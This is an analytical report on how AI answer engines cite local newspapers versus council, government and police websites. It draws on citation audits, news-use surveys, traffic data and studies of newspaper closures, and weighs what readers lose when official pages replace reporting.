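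Searchable's two figures for the local press are so far apart that a small test could provide strong evidence about which is right. Someone could ask ChatGPT 20 questions, each about a different town, on a mix of subjects like Searchable's. The chance that none of the 20 answers would link to a local newspaper is below 1% if the true rate is 21.2%, and 83% if it is 0.9%. A test that small couldn't rank individual newspapers or detect a change of a few percentage points.

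### What takes the local outlet's place

The table sets out the six audits that bear most closely on local, regional or domestic outlets.

| Place and date | Questions | Tools | What filled the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2024 | Events in three cities, and politics | ChatGPT | National titles with OpenAI deals, and blogs |
| Australia, 2024 | Seven global news prompts | Copilot | American and European media |
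| Latin America, events of spring 2025 | 1,901 national news events | Four models and three search engines | Foreign news outlets (the study counted only news) |
| Britain, October–November 2025 | 100 general news questions | Four | Leading national outlets, then government sites |
| Canada, February 2026 | National stories, with and without web search | Four | Large national outlets and government agencies |
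| Britain, published October 2026 | 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities | Five | Council, government and police sites |

In all the audits, a few large outlets received a large share of the citations to journalism. The audits that tested several tools also found big differences between the tools. AI Overviews cited the BBC for 52.5% of IPPR's questions, and ChatGPT never cited it. In Canada, Gemini linked to domestic news more than twice as often as ChatGPT did.

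The studies disagree about what replaces the local outlet, and much of the disagreement comes from the questions they asked. Councils publish a great deal about planning and roadworks, which Searchable asked about, but nothing about the top global stories, so they could not have filled the gap in Koskie's summaries. A low count for local news may only mean that the prompts were not about a particular place. In BuzzStream's 4 million citations, local news sites received 0.18% of the links to news, or roughly 1,000 links, but its prompts had almost no local angle.

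There is also evidence from within single studies, where the tools and dates stay the same. In Muck Rack's May data, journalism appeared for 46% of questions about industry trends (McCormick, 2026, *What is AI actually reading*), more than double the rate for how-to questions, which drew more on reference works and companies' own pages. A local question such as "When is my bin collection?" is more like a how-to question than one about a trend.

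No audit on Searchable's scale seems to exist for towns outside Britain, but the public relations firm 5WPR ran a very small test in July 2026. It asked ChatGPT and Gemini about grocery shops in three American cities, including Tampa. 5WPR's *Why regional grocery chains appear first in local AI answers* concludes that answers to questions about a named city drew on local media, which write about regional chains. No public body ranks supermarkets, so there was no official page to cite instead. The result suggests that answer engines can find local journalism when a question needs it.

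The questions do not explain everything, however. When Mahadevan asked ChatGPT about named cities in 2024, it linked to national titles and property blogs. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) describes another early audit, in which Li and Sinnamon (2024) collected over 1,000 answers from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity to 48 questions of public interest. American commercial and news sites dominated the sources and government material was scarce, although one would expect government pages to do well on such questions. The tools probably cite public bodies more now than they did then, as Muck Rack's figures also suggest.

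A site that looks local does not always belong to a local newsroom. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported that, shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, ChatGPT cited political sites posing as local news outlets. An audit that sorted websites by name alone could mistake these citations for citations of local journalism.

The early and recent audits asked different questions, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from the questions and how much from changes in the tools. To help separate the two, a researcher could repeat the old questions, putting Koskie's seven prompts to Copilot and asking ChatGPT what is happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami, on enough days to even out chance. If city government pages now appeared where the *New York Post* and the property blogs did in 2024, the questions could not be the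 reason.

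## How many people ask AI about local matters, and what happens to publishers' traffic

Researchers wrote or chose the questions in the audits described so far, so the results do not show how often residents ask such questions. If hardly anyone in Aldermouth asks ChatGPT about Mill Lane, the *Gazette* loses little when the answer links only to the council. Surveys and a figure from OpenAI give a rough idea of how many people ask, but there is much less evidence on lost visits.

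### How many people use AI for news

In Ofcom's *News Report 2026*, published in September 2026, 21% of UK adults said they had used AI for news in the past month. According to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, the regulator interviewed 5,397 people and asked this question for the first time, so it has no earlier figure to compare. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used by 13%. Use was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 37%.

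The Reuters Institute's yearly survey of 48 countries and territories gives a much lower figure. Only 4% of people in the UK had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, the same as in 2025, while the worldwide figure rose from 7% to 10%, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026). The UK ranked last, which may be partly because only 6% of people there trust AI answers. Worldwide, only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

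The different periods explain only part of the gap between 21% and 4%. If 4% of adults used a chatbot for news each week, and nobody did so in more than one week, the total over a month (about 4.3 weeks) would be about 17%. Many people must come back from week to week, so the monthly figure would be well below that.

Differences in the samples probably don't explain the rest of the gap. The Institute polls people online, with quotas for age, gender and region (*United Kingdom*, 2026). Ofcom conducts about three in ten interviews face to face, so it probably reaches more people who rarely go online, which should make its figure lower.

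The definitions probably matter more. Ofcom changed its survey in 2025 to capture news people come across by chance. Its results also cover any "AI app or service", which some people may take to include the summaries on Google's results page. The Institute asked only about standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). So the 4% is the better estimate of how many people in Britain use a chatbot for news in a given week, while the 21% is the better estimate of how many come across news through AI at all.

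British use may have grown slightly even though the figure is flat. The Reuters Institute treats changes of two percentage points or less as statistically insignificant, so a rise from 4% to 5%, which is an increase of a quarter, would not count as a change. For most people, AI supplements other ways of getting news. Ofcom found that only 5% of adults rely entirely on intermediaries, which include social media and search engines as well as AI tools.

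### Where people look for local information

Neither of those AI figures is specifically about local news, but Ofcom surveys local media separately. In 2026, 95% of adults used local news or information, most often through word of mouth (54%), social media (48%) and television (42%), according to Ofcom's *More trends from our latest research* (2026). The figures for word of mouth and social media are about twice those in the 2025 Ofcom survey that Bisiani and Mitchell cite, so the questions probably differed. Ofcom's summary lists the BBC's website, app and regional bulletins among the most-used sources, but does not mention AI tools or council websites.

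For an earlier edition, Ofcom's *Local Media Survey*, the polling company Yonder questioned 2,778 adults in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 35% followed local government information, such as council updates. Yonder asked 637 of this group where they got it. Local groups on social media were the most common answer (28%), followed by the BBC's website or app (16%), search engines (16%) and the websites or apps of local and regional newspapers (15%).

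The published charts have no category for council websites or AI tools. People who found the council's page through Google presumably chose "search engines", and some of the 7% who chose "none of these" may have gone straight to the council. The survey therefore cannot show how many people already got council news from the council before answer engines existed. It does show that newspapers were far from the usual source, so an answer engine that sends a resident to the council may often be replacing a Facebook group rather than a newspaper.

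In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked people in 45 of its markets about more kinds of local information, including which kinds they had looked at in the past week and which source they thought was best for each. The table draws on its *Local news* (2025). The table's right-hand column shows the percentage who preferred local newspapers, radio or television minus the percentage who preferred search engines or social media.

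| Kind of local information | Looked at in the past week | Lead of local news media, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| News stories, such as crimes and accidents | 49% | +13 |
| Activities and culture | 38% | −6 |
| Services, such as bus times and weather | 37% | −11 |
| Politics and government | 32% | +16 |
| Things to buy and sell | 26% | −23 |
| Notices of births, deaths and marriages | 19% | +10 |

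The UK broadly follows this pattern. People there who followed local politics still rated local newspapers the best source for it, while social media led for activities and culture. The Institute suggests that people get information about a road closure from whichever source is most convenient, because publishers can hardly make it deeper or better.

An answer engine that takes information about roadworks from the council's website therefore competes with newspapers on a subject where they had already lost much of their audience. It threatens them more on planning disputes and council votes, where many readers still prefer a newspaper. This distinction isn't clear-cut, though, because people who use a search engine often find a newspaper's page.

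### About a million prompts a week

OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News*, a newsletter from February 2026, puts the number of local news prompts in ChatGPT at about 1 million a week. Most are about community events and local businesses, crime and emergency response, or legislation, courts and public policy. The share about weather, disasters and school closures more than quadrupled after 17 January, as a winter storm arrived. OpenAI does not say whether the weekly figure covers the United States or the whole world, or what it counts as a local news prompt.

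A million prompts a week is a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic. The best published total is from mid-2025, when users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, about 330 million of them from the United States, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. That makes about 17.5 billion a week, so local news would account for about one prompt in 17,500. If OpenAI counted only American prompts, it would be about one in 2,300.

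These shares are probably too high, because the message total is more than six months older than the count of local prompts, and ChatGPT kept growing in between. It had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives more than 900 million for early 2026, and says OpenAI has not updated its official message total. If messages grew at the same rate as users, local news made up only about one prompt in 22,500. By November, weekly users had reached 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by OpenAI's Adam Fry.

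Searchable estimates that up to 10% of news-related prompts are for local news, Press Gazette reports. Both figures could be right, even though Searchable's sounds much larger, because it is a share of news prompts only and people use ChatGPT mostly for other things. If a million local prompts a week were 10% of news prompts, ChatGPT would receive 10 million news prompts a week.

The surveys suggest a higher number. Tobitt reports that 6% of people in the United States use chatbots for news each week, which would be about 16 million adults. Even if each asked only one question a week and a tenth of those were local, they would send 1.6 million local prompts a week from the United States alone, though not all to ChatGPT.

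Perhaps the local share is well below 10%, or survey respondents overstate how often they use chatbots for news. OpenAI may also leave questions about bin collections or bus times out of its count. Press Gazette does not explain how Searchable, which runs none of the tools it tested, estimated what people type into them. The 10% figure is given as "up to", so it is a maximum and can't be read as an average.

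Public bodies keep the records on most of the subjects in Searchable's audit, but OpenAI's list of topics begins with events and local businesses, for which a theatre, a shop or a newspaper is often the better source. If such questions make up a large part of what people ask, Searchable's 81.3% overstates how often ChatGPT sends residents to official websites. OpenAI gave no percentages for the topics, so nobody outside the company can reweight Searchable's results to match the questions people ask.

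### Visits from Google and from chatbots

Google search has been a major source of visits for many publishers. Chartbeat, which measures publishers' audiences, found that search sent 33% fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. In the United States, the fall was 38%, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*.

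AI summaries probably contributed to this, but the timing alone does not show how much. Google also changes its rankings, and people have become less interested in news. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, the share of people in the UK who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 70% in 2015 to 37% in 2026.

Donnelly told Press Gazette that visits from AI tools rose by 770% in the year to June 2025, according to a report on data from the web analytics company Similarweb. He said this growth was for large global news brands.

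Even after such growth, AI tools can still send a publisher far fewer visits than Google. Suppose a publisher starts the year with 100,000 visits a month from Google and 50 from AI tools. Growth of 770% would multiply the 50 by 8.7, to 435. If visits from Google fell by a third over the same year, the publisher would lose about 33,000 visits a month and gain 385, just over 1% of the loss. For the gain to cover the whole loss, AI tools would have had to send about 4,300 visits a month at the start, or 4.3% as many as Google.

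Survey answers about clicking seem more encouraging. Tobitt reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to original sources. Among all respondents in 27 markets, including those who never use chatbots, the Reuters Institute found that 4% often click through from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news.

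In the UK, 4% of all respondents use chatbots for news and 1% often click through from a chatbot, which suggests that about a quarter of those users often click through. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 43%.

The Institute warns that people may also misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds more responsible. Someone who "often" clicks may still ignore most links. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source. A resident checking the result of a planning vote might well choose the council's minutes even if the newspaper's link were beside them.

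A rough calculation can indicate how many visits depend on chatbots' choice of links today. The UK has about 56 million people aged 16 or over, so 4% is about 2.2 million. Suppose each asks ten news questions a week, one of them local. If 21.2% of the answers link to a local newspaper and readers follow the link 5% of the time, the country's local newspapers together receive about 23,000 visits a week from chatbots. If only 0.9% of answers have such a link, they receive about 1,000.

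The ten questions and the 5% are guesses, and either could be several times too low. But the *Manchester Evening News* alone reached 8.9 million people in April 2026, so even ten times as many visits would make little difference to the sector.

The calculation leaves out Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which probably matter more. Someone who searches Google for "Mill Lane flats" may see an AI summary without choosing to use an AI tool. Publishers also have far more visits to lose from Google than from chatbots.

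### Audiences of British local news sites

The best public audience figures for British regional publishers come from Ipsos iris, which combines a panel of 10,000 people with data from participating websites. Brooker found that only 16 of the 75 biggest local news sites had more readers in April 2026 than a year earlier.

The results differ by owner. Of Reach's 35 sites, 31 lost engagement, and Leicestershire Live's audience fell by 83%. Newsquest owned 11 of the 16 sites that grew, including the *Oxford Mail* (up 88%) and the *Dorset Echo* (up 154%).

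Reach blames its loss of readers mainly on Google Discover, which began to favour video and posts by ordinary users. Surrey Live's audience had more than quadrupled by early 2025, probably because Discover promoted its health stories, but then fell by three-quarters by April 2026. David Higgerson of Reach says much of the lost audience lived outside the areas its titles cover. Figures for the *Manchester Evening News* fit this account. Its audience fell by 24% but the total time people spent on it by only 6%, which suggests that mostly casual readers left.

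The use of answer engines does not easily explain why one company's sites shrank while another's grew, since readers of both can use Google's AI features. Answer engines may still have taken some visits from all publishers, and Newsquest might have grown faster without them.

Newsquest also names planning, courts and crime among its most popular topics. Searchable found that ChatGPT relies heavily on official websites for much the same subjects, but many people evidently still want a newspaper's account of them. The Ipsos figures measure readers and minutes but not how people reached each site, so they don't show whether visits from search rose or fell.

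### Visits lost to official pages

No published data series measures how many visits newspapers lose because an answer engine cites an official page instead. Suppose a resident asks ChatGPT about the Mill Lane flats, reads two paragraphs based on the planning register and closes the app. Without ChatGPT, she might have found the *Gazette*'s story through Google, opened the council's page instead, asked in a Facebook group or not bothered. The *Gazette* has lost a visit only in the first case, and it cannot tell which case applies because she does not appear in its traffic records.

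Chartbeat's figures have the same limitation on a larger scale. They measure the fall in visits from Google search, but not what people read instead. A local newspaper's count would have fallen just as much if a national newspaper or the BBC had supplied the facts in an AI summary.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could recruit a few thousand residents and use a browser extension to change their search results for a month. One group would see ordinary results without AI answers, a second would see the usual AI answers, and a third would see those answers plus a link to a relevant local story. Comparing newspaper visits in the first two groups would measure the effect of AI answers as a whole. Comparing the second and third would measure how many visits newspapers lose when the answer leaves them out.

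The click data that Google began giving publishers on 1 December cannot replace such a test, because they count the visits that Google's AI features send to a newspaper, and an answer that cites only the council sends none.

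## What readers gain and lose when an official page replaces a news report

A newspaper loses money when an answer engine sends its readers to the council's website instead. Readers who only want to know what the council decided may lose nothing, but those who want to know whether the councillors treated the neighbours fairly are probably worse off.

### The case for official pages

Public bodies have special authority over some facts because their decisions make those facts true. If a council notice allows building work from 8am, a newspaper that prints 7am is wrong. Reporters can only copy such facts, and may make mistakes. The notice is also complete and free to read.

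Many news reports are official text with light editing. Axios' *Police Facebook pages overrepresent Black suspects* (2022) quotes John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, on how local news stations in the United States use police posts: "They just cut and paste the language into the news stories." An answer engine that links to the police instead of such a story helps the reader a little, because it is then obvious that the police wrote the words.

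Councils in England also have a government code of practice that does not apply to newspapers. It asks them to keep their publicity objective and even-handed, and not to spend public money persuading residents to take a particular view on a policy question. This makes propaganda on a council website less likely, but a council following the code will also include little of the argument about a contested decision.

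Specialists who grade sources tend to put original records first. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tests AI answers about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders helped write the test's standards. The test sorts cited sources into six types, which the paper lists in this order: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal. It separately marks state-controlled media such as RT, but not government websites that publish official records.

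The researchers call the six types tiers but do not publish how many points each is worth, so the gap in score between a council page and a newspaper story could be large or trivial. The score also does not yet reflect whether a source is competent on the point in question, although Forum AI plans to add this. For now, a council's record of a planning vote would presumably count as primary whether the user asked for the result or if the vote was fair.

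Models with higher source scores were not reliably more accurate. Among the four models that Forum AI tested, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source score, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for sources, and 91.1% of its answers had no false claims. Claude's answers were longer and so had more chances to include a false claim, but its error rate per claim was also higher (4.3% against 0.85%). The four models differ in many other ways, so better sources might still improve any one model's answers.

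One risk of citing local news sites is that some are fake. When NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the 2026 midterm elections, 19 of the answers cited a network of political sites, and 17 of those 19 cited one posing as a local news outlet. Anyone can set up a site called the *Aldermouth Beacon*, whereas only public bodies can register a ".gov.uk" address.

### What a reporter can add

Local reporting is most valuable when a public body has no reason to publish something, or has a reason not to. Bell, a small city near Los Angeles with a median household income of about $30,000, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. By 2010, the town manager's salary had risen from $72,000 to $787,637. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) recounts that residents had wondered for years how their officials lived so well, and many had tried without success to interest the media.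 *Los Angeles Times* reporters investigated in July 2010. Two months later, the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million.

A reporter can also help readers by pointing out facts that aren't secret. In the Mill Lane case, the earlier refusal and the cut in affordable flats were both in the council's files.

The Minneapolis police department's first account of George Floyd's death shows how misleading an official statement can be. On the morning of 26 May 2020, the department sent reporters a statement headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". It said the man had physically resisted arrest and that officers had noticed his medical distress after handcuffing him, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis police cite 'fluid' situation for troubling misinformation* (2020). KRDO's *How Minneapolis Police first described the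 murder of George Floyd* points out that the statement ran to nearly 200 words without mentioning that officers had held Floyd on the ground or that one had a knee on his neck. That officer, Derek Chauvin, whom a jury later convicted of murder, had knelt on Floyd's neck and back for 9 minutes and 29 seconds.

The department's spokesman, John Elder, denied any intent to deceive. He had relied on sergeants and on a computer log of messages between officers and dispatchers, which did not mention the use of force. According to Axios' *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder* (2021), he had not watched the body-camera footage, which he said would have taken hours to obtain. The county's chief public defender told the Star Tribune that she was not at all surprised "that the police lied in their report", because her office often dealt with official accounts that video later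 disproved. But if Elder's explanation is right, an official page can be badly wrong about the main point even when its author is honest.

The case is weaker evidence for newspapers than it first appears. A 17-year-old bystander, not a reporter, filmed the video that showed the police statement was wrong, and a newspaper that rewrote the statement that morning would have repeated the error. Readers who saw only the statement would still have missed the later reporting, in which the *Star Tribune* compared the statement with the video, reported that the police chief did not know where the false information had come from, and quoted a city council member who was still looking for answers.

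One false statement is weak evidence about police communication in general, but there is systematic evidence that police posts give a subtly skewed picture of who is arrested. Grunwald, Nyarko and Rappaport (2022), in *Police agencies on Facebook overreport on Black suspects*, collected every post from almost 14,000 Facebook pages run by US law enforcement agencies. Between 2010 and 2019, 32% of the posts that mentioned race and crime described Black suspects, while Black people made up 20% of those arrested, according to Stanford Law School's *How Social Media Posts Shape Our Perceptions About Crime*. Users shared these posts widely. Among the posts Facebook users saw, Black suspects were overrepresented by 25 percentage points relative to local arrest rates.

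The distortion comes from which crimes the police choose to post about, so every post could be accurate and checking a cited page for errors would not reveal it. The percentages are specific to American police, Facebook and race, and arrests are an imperfect baseline because they too depend on police decisions. But British police forces also choose which arrests and appeals to publish, and their websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime in Searchable's study.

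It is less clear whether local news corrects for this. SIEPR's *Police Facebook posts disproportionately highlight crimes involving Black suspects, study finds* quotes the three researchers as writing that traditional media can "constrain and filter" what the police put out, but Rappaport's remark about cutting and pasting suggests that many newsrooms do no filtering. Police could also get around reporters without answer engines. *Reaching and engaging people*, a study of American police departments' tweets, cites a survey in which about 96% of 539 agencies had a social media account by 2016.

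Journalists sometimes keep a better record than the government does. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021) compares official death records with three outside databases, one of them compiled by the *Guardian*, to estimate how many police killings the official records miss. But local newspapers also have gaps in their coverage, especially of businesses they depend on. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which local media played down pollution by the chemical company DuPont, the area's largest employer.

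### Places that lost their newspapers

If local reporters keep officials in check, losing a newspaper should do a town measurable harm. Gao and colleagues looked for that harm in the interest American local governments pay on the bonds they sell to borrow money. Investors demand a higher yield if they think a government is wasteful or hard to assess.

The researchers identified 204 closures between 1996 and 2015 in counties that previously had no more than three daily newspapers. They also counted mergers and dailies that cut back to fewer than four days a week. From three years after a closure, yields on new bonds were 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher. The researchers put the added cost of an average bond issue at about $650,000, but that assumes an increase of ten basis points ($65 million × 0.1% × ten years). An increase that large is typical only of bonds repaid from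 a specific project's income. At 5.5 basis points, the same calculation gives about $360,000.

Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and raise its borrowing costs, so the researchers compared each county with a neighbour of similar size that had its own newspaper. They still found a difference in yields of 7.3 basis points. Closures raised yields by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers but had no significant effect in counties with many, whereas a decline in the local economy should have raised yields in both.

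The third test used Craigslist, a classified advertising site that took income from newspapers as it spread across the country. Newspaper closures that followed its arrival raised yields by four to six basis points. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because Craigslist also weakened newspapers that stayed open, and their thinner coverage could have raised yields too. Together, the three tests make a good case that losing a newspaper raised borrowing costs slightly.

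In *No News is Bad News*, Matherly and Greenwood (2023) studied 65 closures of major American daily newspapers, comparing the change in federal corruption prosecutions in the affected court districts with the change elsewhere over the same years. After a closure, corruption cases per head rose by 7.3%, charges by 6.8% and defendants by 6.0%. Drug prosecutions did not rise, which suggests that prosecutors had not simply become more aggressive. A similar comparison in Brazil gave a larger but less certain increase of about 13%. New non-profit newsrooms and online news sites did not noticeably offset the effect.

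It is unclear why prosecutions rose. The researchers tested whether worse candidates had entered office and whether officials had faced less scrutiny, and found no support for either explanation. They suspect that corrupt officials thought they were less likely to be caught, but they have little direct evidence for this.

By the researchers' rough count of dates in charging documents, an average of about nine years passed between the start of a crime and the charge. Yet the rise in charges was already statistically significant in the second year after a closure, so many of the charges must concern schemes that began while the newspaper was still publishing. The closure cannot have started those schemes, though officials may have grown bolder within them.

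Neither study is about citations. If ChatGPT never links to the *Gazette*, the paper's reporter still attends the planning committee, the councillors still know she is there, and lenders can still read her stories. The person who asked ChatGPT misses her reporting, but the rest of the town doesn't lose it as it would if the paper closed. Even a closure had no significant effect on borrowing costs where many newspapers remained.

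Missing citations could be connected to these findings in two ways. First, a newspaper that loses enough visits may have to cut reporters or close. Waldman (2026), in *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News*, told a US Senate committee that AI would cause further losses of this kind, and that AI answers would then get worse because there would be less local reporting to draw on. His organisation's coalition includes publishers' associations, and there is still little evidence on how many visits local newspapers lose this way. Second, officials fear investigations partly because residents will hear about them, so a newspaper that answer engines don't cite could lose some of its influence even if its newsroom stays the same size. Nobody seems to have tested this.

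### Vetted sources and the open web

A developer worried about weak sources could limit an answer engine to pages that someone has already checked. In a study from Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks this would have. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on whether to resume membership talks.

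The researchers generated 287 questions and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once using only the service's archive of about 670 articles and once searching the open web. Experts had written the archive's articles between 2011 and 2013. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and marked any cited source they thought unsuitable.

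The table shows how often the reviewers' assessments were favourable. The last three rows cover only answers that addressed the question.

| Reviewers' judgement | Archive only | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answer addresses the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Sources relevant | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The model answered nearly twice as many questions with the open web as with the archive, but when the archive did cover a question, the answers based on it were usually as good or better. The small difference in accuracy could be chance. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material was insufficient.

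Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the archive answers. The percentages are not comparable because reviewers could mark archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. In their 77 written comments about web sources, reviewers objected to a partisan outlet in 17 and an opinion piece in 16. In another 15, they objected that the model had cited a secondary report when a primary source was available, which is a reason to link to the planning register.

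The government helps to fund the archive, but experts wrote its articles and its editors are independent. A council's pages about itself lack that independence, so the study gives no reason to trust them on whether the council acted well. The study's finding about coverage applies more readily to council pages. An engine limited to those pages would have little information about why traders oppose the new parking charges. Ideally it would tell the user so, but that may be too much to expect. Einarsson and colleagues cite an Open Data Institute test that used tens of thousands of questions about public services, in which leading models repeatedly failed to indicate when they lacked information.

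In the study's 287 web answers, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The researchers then ran the questions again with the same model and a nearly identical prompt, but collected the citations in a different format. This time RÚV received 50 citations, about 4% of the total. The prompt's list of recommended websites had raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%, but removing it left RÚV's count at 50. An outlet's absence from one audit, including Searchable's, may therefore be partly due to how the researchers collected the answers.

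### Wrong answers despite an official source

In October 2026, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote in the American midterms were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which cites a study of seven AI tools for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Voting rules should be an easy subject for answer engines, because election authorities publish the deadlines and no reporter has a better version.

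Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The same official pages were on the web for every tool, so the differences must come largely from how each one searches, reads and writes. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its developer interface for part of the study. The non-profit said a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results. Microsoft told NPR it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

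Forum AI found the same weakness in a study of eight models, which made more errors on voting logistics than on candidates. One of Google's models gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. In Britain, the think tank Demos put 75 questions about Scotland's 2026 election to five AI services and found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers. ChatGPT's errors included wrong election dates and eligibility rules, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*.

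These reports do not trace each error to a page. A tool may have used last year's deadlines, misread this year's or relied on its training data. Almost half of the answers in the Demos test had no link. For a question like this, a link to the official page may be more useful than the answer, because the reader can open the page and check its date in a few seconds.

### Which questions an official page can settle

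An official page is enough when the public body's own decision answers the reader's question, but not when the reader wants to know whether the body decided or behaved well, because the body would then be judging itself. The table applies this test to some local questions.

| Question | Is the official page enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When will the council empty my bins? | Yes | The council sets the day. |
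| Is the high street closed? | Usually | The council orders the closure, but the work may overrun the published date. |
| Did the committee approve the Mill Lane flats? | Yes | The decision notice is the approval. |
| Why do the neighbours object? | In part | Their letters are in the register, but there are about ninety of them. |
| Was the approval a sound decision? | No | The council would be assessing its own work. |
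| Did officers use too much force in an arrest? | No | The police are a party to the dispute and supply most of the early facts. |

A newspaper story does not settle the last two questions either, but it can report the objections, the history and the replies, which helps readers judge. Sometimes a second official body does more, because a court, a planning inspector or a police watchdog can demand evidence that a reporter cannot. In Minneapolis, the prosecutors' criminal complaint soon added to what the video had shown. However, such bodies look at relatively few cases and often take months or years.

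A question about official conduct can sound as purely factual as one about a road closure. On the morning after Floyd's death, a Minneapolis resident would probably have asked what had happened at 38th Street and Chicago Avenue, and the police statement would have seemed the natural source. An answer engine could reduce the risk of relying on such a statement alone by looking for an account from someone else whenever a public body describes an event in which its own staff took part, and by telling the user if there isn't one.

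ChatGPT draws on about four websites per answer in Searchable's data, so it could usually link to both an official page and a news report. If most of the answers without a newspaper link are about bin days and road closures, residents lose very little. The omission would be serious in answers about contested decisions and police conduct, and Searchable's published results do not show which kind of answer is more common.
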